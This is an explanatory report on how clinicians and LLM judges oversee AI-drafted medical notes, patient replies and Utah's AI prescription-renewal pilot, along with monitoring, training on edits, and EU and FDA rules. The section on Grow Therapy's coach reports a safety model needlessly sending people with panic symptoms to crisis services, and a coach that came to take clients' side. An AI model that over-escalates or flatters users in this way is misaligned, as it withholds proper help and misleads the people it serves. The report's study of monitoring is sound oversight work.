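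Developers already use LLM judges to supply rewards in training, and a hospital could also use one to check drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for notes. The researchers corrected and completed a set of notes, then made a flawed copy of each with a single change. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202.

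Removing a fact was difficult because notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. A hospital that plants omissions to test its doctors will face the same problem.

The team tried eight versions of an ordinary judge, which reads the transcript and the note and gives a verdict or a score. They measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean copy, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

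Omissions are probably hard for a model judge for the same reason they are hard for people. The judge can check a doubtful statement against the transcript, but when it checks for omissions it has no particular statement to look up. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and letting software rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector.

Two methods did much better. Both replace the open question with a list of smaller ones. In the first, a model that hasn't seen the note lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. Another step removes weak items and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. The judge then looks for each fact in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method puts similar instructions into one long prompt and lets the model reason.

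| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary judge, score out of ten, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Averaging the separate checks into one score works badly, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

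Even the better methods provide little reassurance when they find nothing. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, about the rate in the census. The separate check would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag 23 of the other 850 notes. Of the 940 unflagged notes, 113 (12%) would still have an omission, compared with 15% of notes before checking. The single prompt would catch 55 omissions and wrongly flag 53 notes, and 11% of the unflagged notes would still have an omission.

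Results on real scribes' notes were also less clear-cut. With the same settings, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the census notes that had a confirmed omission, but it also flagged 44.2% of those in which the census had found no error. Some of those probably did have omissions, given how strict the census was. After the team chose a new cutoff for these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would therefore have to set the cutoff on its own notes, and clinicians would first have to find a set of notes that are complete.

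Both methods almost always fail to notice when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. The separate check caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. If the medication list omits the cold remedy but the doctor's reasoning mentions it, a careful reader can still find it, but a pharmacist who reads only the list will miss it.

The scores for ordinary judges probably understate how well current models can do. Most of the tests gave the judge no room to reason and limited it to a short answer. More reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, and a Gemini judge working without a list of facts caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. But both models were still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

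### Clinician-written text as a standard

A scribe can be graded by comparing its note with one that a doctor wrote for the same visit. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these reference notes, drawn from the two public collections, against transcripts of the visits. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the UK notes and 7.1 in the US notes. Missing facts were the most common kind, but the notes also contained errors and guesses recorded as diagnoses.

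A developer who treats these notes as correct will therefore penalise a scribe for recording something true that the doctor left out.

But the result doesn't mean that every doctor's note is bad. Doctors leave things out deliberately, because a short note is easier to use and a transcript contains much that nobody needs to reread. A standard that every note fails also can't separate a good note from a dangerous one. Under the lenient standard in the census, nearly every AI-drafted note had an error as well. The transcript is a better reference than the doctor's note for what was said, but a clinician still has to decide what belongs in the note.

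### Drafted replies to patients

In replies to patients, the most important omission may be a question that nobody has asked yet. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A checker that looks in the draft for each fact from her message would have missed the problem, because her message did not mention pregnancy.

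The example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from a hospital's online portal, used nearly all of them for training, and tested models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. Three small models without special training asked about symptoms in 2% and medicines in 5%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. A draft that followed this pattern would answer the Tylenol question by explaining the dose limit, without asking when the patient took the last dose.

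To estimate how much editing a draft would need, a judge model compared it with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. Drafts from the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed an estimated 26% fewer edits than deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply. On average, the draft contained 43% of the clinician's content, and only 20% of the draft matched anything the clinician wrote. For a ten-sentence reply, that implies a draft of about 21 sentences. The clinician would delete 17 of those and add six, making 23 edits instead of 31, but with no draft they would write only ten sentences.

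So the draft saves the clinician from writing roughly four sentences, but the clinician has to read 21 and delete 17. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft may still save time, but the study didn't measure how long the work took. The result for Gemini also comes from only 100 partly synthetic messages.

A low match doesn't mean the draft is wrong, either. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was 24%, slightly less than with Gemini. Clinicians answer the same message in very different ways, so a draft has to suit the particular clinician, and one clinician's reply is a poor test of whether a draft is medically sound.

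Dartmouth also quotes co-author Tim Burdick, a family physician, who reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians edit less than 30% of the content.

Studies of drafts in everyday use haven't found clear time savings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three health systems, clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one trial, physicians spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. In another, clinicians spent the same amount of time but felt less burdened and exhausted. These studies used GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

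The low rates of use are mildly reassuring about safety, because they show that clinicians did not simply send whatever the model wrote. A clinician who dislikes a drafted reply can ignore it and write two lines. Ignoring a drafted visit note is harder, because the doctor must then write the whole note.

In an older experiment, six radiation oncologists judged GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Mass General Brigham reported in 2024 that 58% were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show why the share of unsafe drafts matters more than the share of acceptable ones. A clinician with 50 such drafts a day would get three or four that were unsafe to send unedited, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

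### The case for LLM judges

The best argument for an automated checker is the volume of text. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes 146,681 patient messages from about three months at Stanford Health Care, each with an AI draft and the clinician's reply. A second clinician who spent two minutes on each would need nearly 4,900 hours. A judge model can check all of them without fatigue.

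Judges can also be accurate when the task is narrow. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently graded 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third physician when necessary. A judge model then graded the same exchanges:

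| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge passed | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge flagged 90% of the incorrect answers (its sensitivity) and passed 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). If physicians had read only the flagged answers, they would have read 29% of the total. Among the answers the judge passed, 3.8% were incorrect, compared with 27.8% of all answers.

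"Incorrect" here included incomplete answers, so this judge evidently could detect many omissions. It probably helped that the patient's question shows what the answer should contain. The judge also compared the answer with approved medical guidance and followed a fixed series of decisions. A visit note doesn't answer a question, so a judge checking one must first work out what belongs in it.

The study's assistant and judge used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share some misconceptions. Any that came up in these exchanges are already reflected in the 35 incorrect answers the judge missed, but rare ones may not have come up. The results also don't show how dangerous those 35 answers were. More than a quarter of the assistant's answers were incorrect, and if only 1% had been, about six in seven of the judge's flags would have been false alarms.

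False alarms were also common in *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026), where a judge flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries of psychiatric patients' hospital records and human reviewers upheld only 39. But the judge and the reviewers agreed well on which summaries had any error (kappa 0.77). A judge like this is useful for choosing which summaries a clinician should read, but much less useful for listing what to correct.

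Examples can make a judge more accurate. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-5, clinical texts that each contained at most one planted error. Without examples, the models missed many of the errors. Ten random examples helped them find more but also caused more false alarms. Ten examples chosen for their similarity to the text being checked reduced false alarms by about 15% and helped the models find the sentence with the error. A hospital could collect examples from mistakes its own clinicians have found. The planted errors were all wrong statements, so these results don't apply to omissions.

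### Dividing the work

These results suggest giving the model the comparisons that are tedious for people, and giving clinicians the decisions about what matters:

| Problem | What the model does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| False or altered statements | Compares every statement with the transcript and chart | Decides whether each flagged statement is wrong, using the quoted source |
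| Facts missing from the draft | Lists the critical facts in the source and looks for each one | Decides whether the missing facts matter, and reads the high-risk parts of every note |
| Questions nobody asked | Suggests some | Decides what to ask before reading the draft |
| Errors the model missed | Picks unflagged drafts at random | Checks them against the source |

Checking for omissions and checking for added or altered content need separate prompts, and perhaps separate models. The method that checked a note against a list of facts, one by one, was good at finding omissions but worse than the ordinary judges at finding added or altered content, since adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts.

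A flag should identify the problem. Fox and colleagues point out that their single prompt returns only a score, so the doctor has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The separate check can show that the note omits an allergy to clindamycin and quote the line in which the patient mentioned it, which the doctor can confirm in seconds. The separate check cost about 45 cents a note, ten times as much as the single prompt, but a minute of a doctor's time costs more.

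Clinicians should decide on the essential points before they see the draft or the flags. A doctor could say the two or three most important facts aloud at the end of the visit, which also puts them in the transcript. A nurse answering a portal message could read it and note what to ask before seeing the draft. This takes a few seconds, and it is the only step here that would reliably have led to the question about pregnancy, provided the nurse thought of it.

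When the checker finds nothing, the screen should show what the model compared, for example "doses and allergies checked against the transcript", and make clear that the rest of the note is unchecked. A green tick would be less honest and, as with diagnostic advice, automation bias could lead clinicians to stop looking. On the figures above, more than one in ten unflagged notes would still have an omission.

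## Monitoring after release and returning corrections to training

Clinicians can read every draft while a service is new and small. As it grows, they run out of time, and reviewing drafts well also gets harder. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Most services will therefore eventually switch to reading samples, and someone has to decide when that is safe and what would make them return to reading every draft.

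### Utah's rule for prescription renewals

Utah has published its rule for one such service. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system there to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It then recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

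Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
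| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Phase 2 is a sensible intermediate step because physicians still see every case, so they can measure how the system performs without them before they review only a sample. However, their review no longer protects the individual patient.

The original threshold for leaving phase 1, 250 patients, was weak. The system covers 191 drugs, so that averages fewer than two patients per drug, and physicians might have seen dozens of renewals for common blood pressure pills and none for a blood thinner. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. By the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would put the serious error rate for that group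 below about 1.2%, if the physicians catch every error.

### What the first results show

The state released results from the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out like this for every 1,000 requests:

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
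| Escalated to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 found this overly cautious |

Physicians therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, they would have questioned another 33, more than the roughly 22 that both physicians questioned.

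The choice between 91% and 97% could decide whether a system passes. Utah's newer "care pathway" pilots let AI systems diagnose and treat a few simple conditions, such as mild acne. Physicians in a pilot must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time before the company running it can apply to stop getting approval in advance. That threshold doesn't apply to Doctronic, but if it did, Doctronic's system would pass only with the 97% figure.

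The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation to the medical licensing board makes a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. But the physicians were reviewing the system's recommendations, so automation bias may have raised their agreement with it.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. Acetaminophen is on Doctronic's list of drugs, and if the system doesn't ask about a cold remedy that also contains it, the case looks complete to the physician. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list stronger record requirements among the improvements. A health record would show an abnormal kidney test, but perhaps not a remedy bought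 over the counter.

Doctronic's own physicians supplied all these figures, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic analyzed the cases where the system and the physicians disagreed and told the state that none posed more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

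In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians opposes renewing any prescription without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill, which remained true in August. The agreement's twelve-month term ran until October 2026, with no automatic renewal.

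Meanwhile, Utah is expanding the programme. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care without human review, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations that will test tools and report back to the state, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

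### When to go back to reading everything

In the care pathway pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. This works only if somebody notices the event. When physicians sample 10% of renewals, nine out of ten dangerous ones fall outside the sample, so the service depends on patients and pharmacists to report them.

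To catch a gradual decline, a service needs to set the number of errors that will trigger a return to full review. Suppose it normally makes a serious error in 1% of renewals and physicians check 300 a month, so they expect to find three errors. If the trigger is seven, they will return to full review about once in 30 months even when the error rate hasn't changed. If the error rate triples, they have about an 80% chance of returning to full review in the first month. The service should set the trigger in advance, because after a bad month there will always be some reason to wait for another month's data.

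Some changes, such as a new group of patients, a new drug or a revised guideline, should trigger a return before any errors appear. A sudden fall in escalations also deserves attention because the system may have become overconfident. Utah tries to write its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

A return to full review should usually be limited to the affected drugs, because full review takes a lot of staff. At five minutes each, checking 300 renewals a month takes 25 hours, and checking 3,000 takes 250. A company that employs only enough physicians to check a sample can't return to full review immediately, so it also needs a plan for pausing the service.

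### Choosing which conversations clinicians read

A random sample is good for measuring the error rate but inefficient for finding errors, because most of its cases will have none. Grow Therapy, a US company, combines random and targeted samples to oversee an AI coach that clients use between therapy sessions. Scult and colleagues, three of whom work there, describe 352,649 conversations over ten months.

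One language model writes the coach's replies while another checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the risk seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist. A separate model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and social workers then read some of the conversations. They give priority to safety events and sample at a higher rate from conversations that scored poorly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of conversations the software did not flag.

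Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The scores are therefore useful for directing clinicians' attention, but Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations the model flagged or what either rate was. If it flagged 10%, the flagged conversations would contain only

(4 × 10) / (4 × 10 + 1 × 90) ≈ 31%

of the low-quality ones. It would have to flag 20% to capture half. The random sample of unflagged conversations is therefore essential, because most of the bad ones may be there.

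To estimate the overall rate, the company also has to weight the rate its clinicians find in each group by that group's share of all conversations, as with the high-risk questions in the test by Xiao and colleagues.

The clinicians' reviews led to at least two changes. They noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily. The team adjusted the thresholds and, in a follow-up evaluation, found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger. The clinicians also noticed that the coach took clients' side in conflicts with other people. The team found that the coach's memory of the conversation contributed to this, because the coach gradually adopted the client's view. Giving it less of the earlier conversation improved its score for avoiding excessive agreement.

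An automated measure of clients' mood might never have revealed that second problem. Clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a coach that always agrees with people could produce the same result.

Neither change involved retraining the model. Thresholds and memory settings are quick to change and easy to reverse, so it makes sense to try them first.

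### Monitoring abilities across products

A hospital with many AI tools may receive too few error reports about any one of them to see a pattern. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which pools errors across tools by the ability involved.

Hospitals traditionally monitor each product separately. That suited older medical AI, which did one task, such as predicting sepsis, and usually got worse as the patient population changed. A single language model might write discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions, all of which depend on its ability to summarise. One proposal is to track summarising across all three, and to do the same for other abilities, such as translation and reasoning.

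Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that uses three tools, each of which occasionally leaves out information. The hospital has to pool the errors to discover that they happen when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three tools.

Pooling results across tools makes it easier to tell a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose, for illustration, that three tools each write 1,000 summaries a month and normally omit a critical fact from two of them. One month, each omits a critical fact from four. A single tool would do at least that badly by chance in about one month in seven. The three together would have 12 or more omissions, instead of the usual six, by chance in only about one month in fifty.

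But pooling can also hide a fault in one tool. If one tool's omissions rise from two to seven while the others stay at two, that tool's own record is very unlikely to be chance (less than one in 200). The pooled total of 11 could occur by chance about one time in 23. The two methods are good at finding different problems:

| | Monitoring each product | Monitoring a shared ability |
|---|---|---|
| Finds most easily | A fault in one tool's instructions, data or users | A weakness of the model behind several tools |
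| May miss | A small rise in errors across many tools | A large rise in one tool |
| Requires | Someone responsible for each tool | Central records and a common definition of each error |

A hospital can run both on the same error reports. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring. Central records are also hard to keep complete, since staff may write prompts that nobody else knows about. The paper proposes a method but doesn't test it on real errors, so how much it would find in practice is unknown.

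### How edits become training data

When a clinician edits, approves or rejects a draft, the software can save the result as a training example. An edit produces a pair of answers in which the clinician's version is treated as better. The developer can train a reward model on these pairs or fine-tune the language model on the edited versions. An approval labels the draft "good". These examples cost almost nothing extra and come from real patients' questions. Doctronic's agreement with Utah includes "feedback loops" that incorporate clinical outcomes into training.

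When reviewers' corrections are used for training, an error they miss gets the same label as a good draft. Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 400 are wrong, and reviewers correct 240. The other 160 enter the next training set as accepted. If reviewers change nothing else, about 1.6% of the 9,760 accepted drafts are wrong.

That is still better than the original 4%, so the next model will probably improve. But reviewers find some errors much more easily than others. The 400 errors might break down like this:

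| | Wrong drafts | Corrected | Accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| Omissions | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Total | 400 | 240 | 160 |

Omissions were a quarter of the original errors but are more than half of those that reach the training set. If the next model makes each kind of error at the rate found in the training set, it will make 160 errors in the next 10,000 drafts, and equally careful reviewers will correct about 69 of them. Real models won't copy the rates so exactly.

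Edits have now fallen by 71%, but errors by only 60% and omissions by only 15%. The reviewers are just as careful as before, but their sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 43% because the remaining errors are harder to see. A manager who tracks only edits would overestimate the model's improvement and might decide that it needs less review.

The damage is worse if the developer also uses accepted drafts as the correct answers in a test, because a new model could then score lower for including information the old one left out.

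A clinician may edit a model's draft because it is wrong, because they prefer a different tone or because a new test result has arrived. If the developer treats all these edits as corrections, the model may learn to copy one doctor's style or to state test results that weren't in its input. The developer could separate most of these cases by asking the clinician to choose a reason with one click ("wrong", "missing", "style" or "new information").

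Developers should also weigh corrections by the harm they prevent. A needless escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time, while a wrong renewal can injure someone. In the Utah results, physicians found 87 of every 1,000 requests needlessly escalated and questioned at most 65 renewals, so counting each correction equally would favour approval. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Utah's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce the system's caution, which seems right.

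### Auditing accepted drafts against the source

The 160 missed errors are in drafts that nobody edited, so studying edits can't reveal them. The clinic needs a second clinician to check a random sample of accepted drafts.

Suppose auditors check 500 of the 9,760 accepted drafts and find eight errors, or 1.6%. That suggests about 156 errors among all the accepted drafts. The reviewers corrected 240, so their sensitivity is about 240/(240 + 156), or 61%. With only eight errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 75%. But this estimate is based on the model's own errors and on reviewers doing their ordinary jobs, so it avoids the main problems with planted errors.

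The auditors need the source material, such as the transcript, the patient's original message or the health record. If they see only the finished note, they will miss many of the same omissions as the first reviewer, and their audit will seem to confirm that the reviewer did well. They also should not know which reviewer approved the draft.

The audit can also improve the training data. When auditors find a missed error, the developer can correct that example and search for similar ones. For high-risk content, such as doses, the developer could train only on drafts that an auditor has checked. It should keep some audited cases out of training so that it has a reliable test for the next model.

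### What an update does to earlier review

All this evidence applies to the version of the system that the clinicians reviewed. Kellogg and colleagues point out that customers may not always know when a vendor has changed a model's weights. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's report that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

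An update can change a system's behavior without changing the model's weights. When Grow Therapy shortened its coach's memory, the coach handled clients' conflicts differently. For review, a version therefore includes the instructions, memory settings, safety thresholds and any reference material, as well as the model.

Utah's thresholds for Doctronic are numbers of patients or prescriptions, which can span several versions of the system. If the company changes the system after 200 of the 250 prescriptions in a group, only the last 50 are direct evidence about the new version. Fifty prescriptions without a serious error put the rate of such errors below 6%, whereas 250 would put it below 1.2%. The count should restart when the company adopts a new model, though restarting it after every small change would be excessive.

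Grow Therapy tests every new set of instructions for its coach before release. A language model scores the coach's replies in simulated conversations, and the team compares a sample of its scores with human ratings. If the new version passes, the company gives it to some clients and compares the results with the current version's.

A hospital could use its audited cases to compare the old and new versions, with clinicians reading the answers that differ. These cases must not have been in the new model's training data, or the model could do well by repeating what it had learned, mistakes included. If the results are good, clinicians should read every output again for a while before returning to samples. (Regulators have their own rules for changes to approved devices, which the next section covers.)

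The hospital also has to know when the vendor updates the model. Its contract can require the vendor to give notice and to keep the old version available during testing. In case the vendor forgets, the hospital can send the model the same few hundred questions every week. Individual answers will vary by chance, but a sudden change in how often the answers include a question about the last dose of Tylenol would be a good reason to call the vendor and to resume reading every draft until the change is explained.

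## Showing compliance: what a clinician's sign-off can prove

A hospital that tests every update may still have to show a regulator or a court that it used the model lawfully. It can offer many signatures from clinicians who approved the model's drafts, but each signature is evidence about one output for one patient, and most of the legal requirements are not about individual outputs.

### What the signature covers

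A pharmacist who signs a drafted reply to the Tylenol question can attest that they read it, that it agrees with the label, and that it suits this patient as far as the record shows. A log of which sources the pharmacist opened, and for how long, would support this. If the pharmacist signed four seconds after the draft appeared, the signature is very little evidence that they checked the reply.

Other questions need evidence that the pharmacist doesn't have:

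| Question | What a clinician might notice | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have the right to use the data? | Nothing | Licences, consent or another legal basis, and the purpose for which someone first collected the data |
| Did it de-identify patients' records properly? | A name that turns up in an output | A record of the method, and a specialist's attempt to re-identify people |
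| Do the data represent this hospital's patients? | Odd advice for one group, after many cases | Patient numbers and error rates for each group |
| Is the system secure? | An obvious breach | Tests by outside security specialists, and access logs |
| Is this the version that the hospital tested? | A change of style | Version numbers, a change log, and test results for both versions |

De-identification shows why these questions need specialists. The US health privacy rules (HIPAA) allow two methods. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, provided it doesn't know that what remains could still identify a patient. Or a statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small and document why. A clinician can spot a name that the software missed, but is rarely qualified to judge whether a rare disease, an age and a profession together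 identify one person.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients and AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Most software intended to recommend a diagnosis or treatment needs that approval. An AI scribe that only writes notes may well not count as high-risk.

The amended rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require developers to document where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it. Developers must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be sufficiently representative of the intended patients and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers may not be able to get very close to error-free, complete data for a model that learned from trillions of tokens.

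Many medical products also run on another company's general model, and their developers may know little more about that model's pretraining data than the hospital does. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training content. The summary names large datasets and heavily used websites, so a pharmacist couldn't use it to find a forum post with the wrong dose limit for Tylenol.

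The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It does not require a clinician to approve every medical output. Supervision or auditing could be enough where it suits the risk.

Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is weak protection, given how often flawed advice misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistan trial. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a nurse 200 drafts an hour to review creates automation bias that the developer can't remove.

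Hospitals have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that many organisations would offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better proof would be the reviewers' workload, their measured sensitivity, and a rota showing who can switch the system off overnight.

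None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies, but the same regulation weakened it, so employers needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Device and data protection laws also apply now.

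A system that is on the market before its compliance date doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to describe changes as minor. The regulation doesn't specify whether new weights or new instructions count as a significant change for a language model.

Medical devices could still leave this part of the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would reform device law and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, exempt devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones. In May 2026, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports, Parliament and the member states agreed to keep devices fully within the Act, but that agreement was part of the Omnibus, and the device reform is a separate bill. *EU-Beratungen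 zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from Germany's TÜV association, warns that the reform could reverse the decision. The association's members have an interest in the outcome because testing products is their business. Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### The FDA's rules

In the US, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of that law. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

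- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patients' records or guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the two resulting groups of software, one that the FDA regulates as devices and one that it exempts. The clinician's review matters a lot legally because a developer of exempt software doesn't have to show the FDA that its recommendations are accurate, on the theory that a professional can check them. If the professional can't, nobody may have checked whether the recommendations are accurate.

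Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other criteria. A list prompts the clinician to compare options, though it prompts little comparison when only one is plausible.

Urgency can still disqualify software from the exemption. According to National Law Review, the FDA will consider both time pressure and the level of automation when deciding whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". The same software might receive a routine Tylenol question, which probably isn't time-critical, and a call about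 a toddler who has swallowed an unknown number of caplets, which surely is.

The exemption never covers software that advises patients directly. If its developer intends it for diagnosis or treatment, the ordinary device policies apply.

The FDA also has a procedure for planned changes to regulated devices. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a developer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, sets out how each will be made and tested, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might cover retraining on newer notes and set a minimum score for the new version. Such a plan is harder to write for a product that runs on another company's model, because that company may change or withdraw the model for its own reasons.

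Changes are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates, and another study in which companies had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices. Exempt software needs no change plan, so a hospital that wants one has to get it by contract.

### Can a clinician review the basis of an answer?

Suppose an exempt tool tells a pharmacist that a patient may take two more caplets at 6 p.m. The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include: the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the clinician should get relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. If the training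 data are closed, the pharmacist's position is roughly this:

| Possible part of the "basis" | Can the pharmacist check it? |
|---|---|
| The patient took two caplets at noon | Yes, by asking or reading the message |
| The label allows two every six hours | Yes, by opening the label |
| The tool did well in validation | Only by trusting the supplier's account |
| The training data were sound | No |
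| The reasoning on the screen produced the answer | No |

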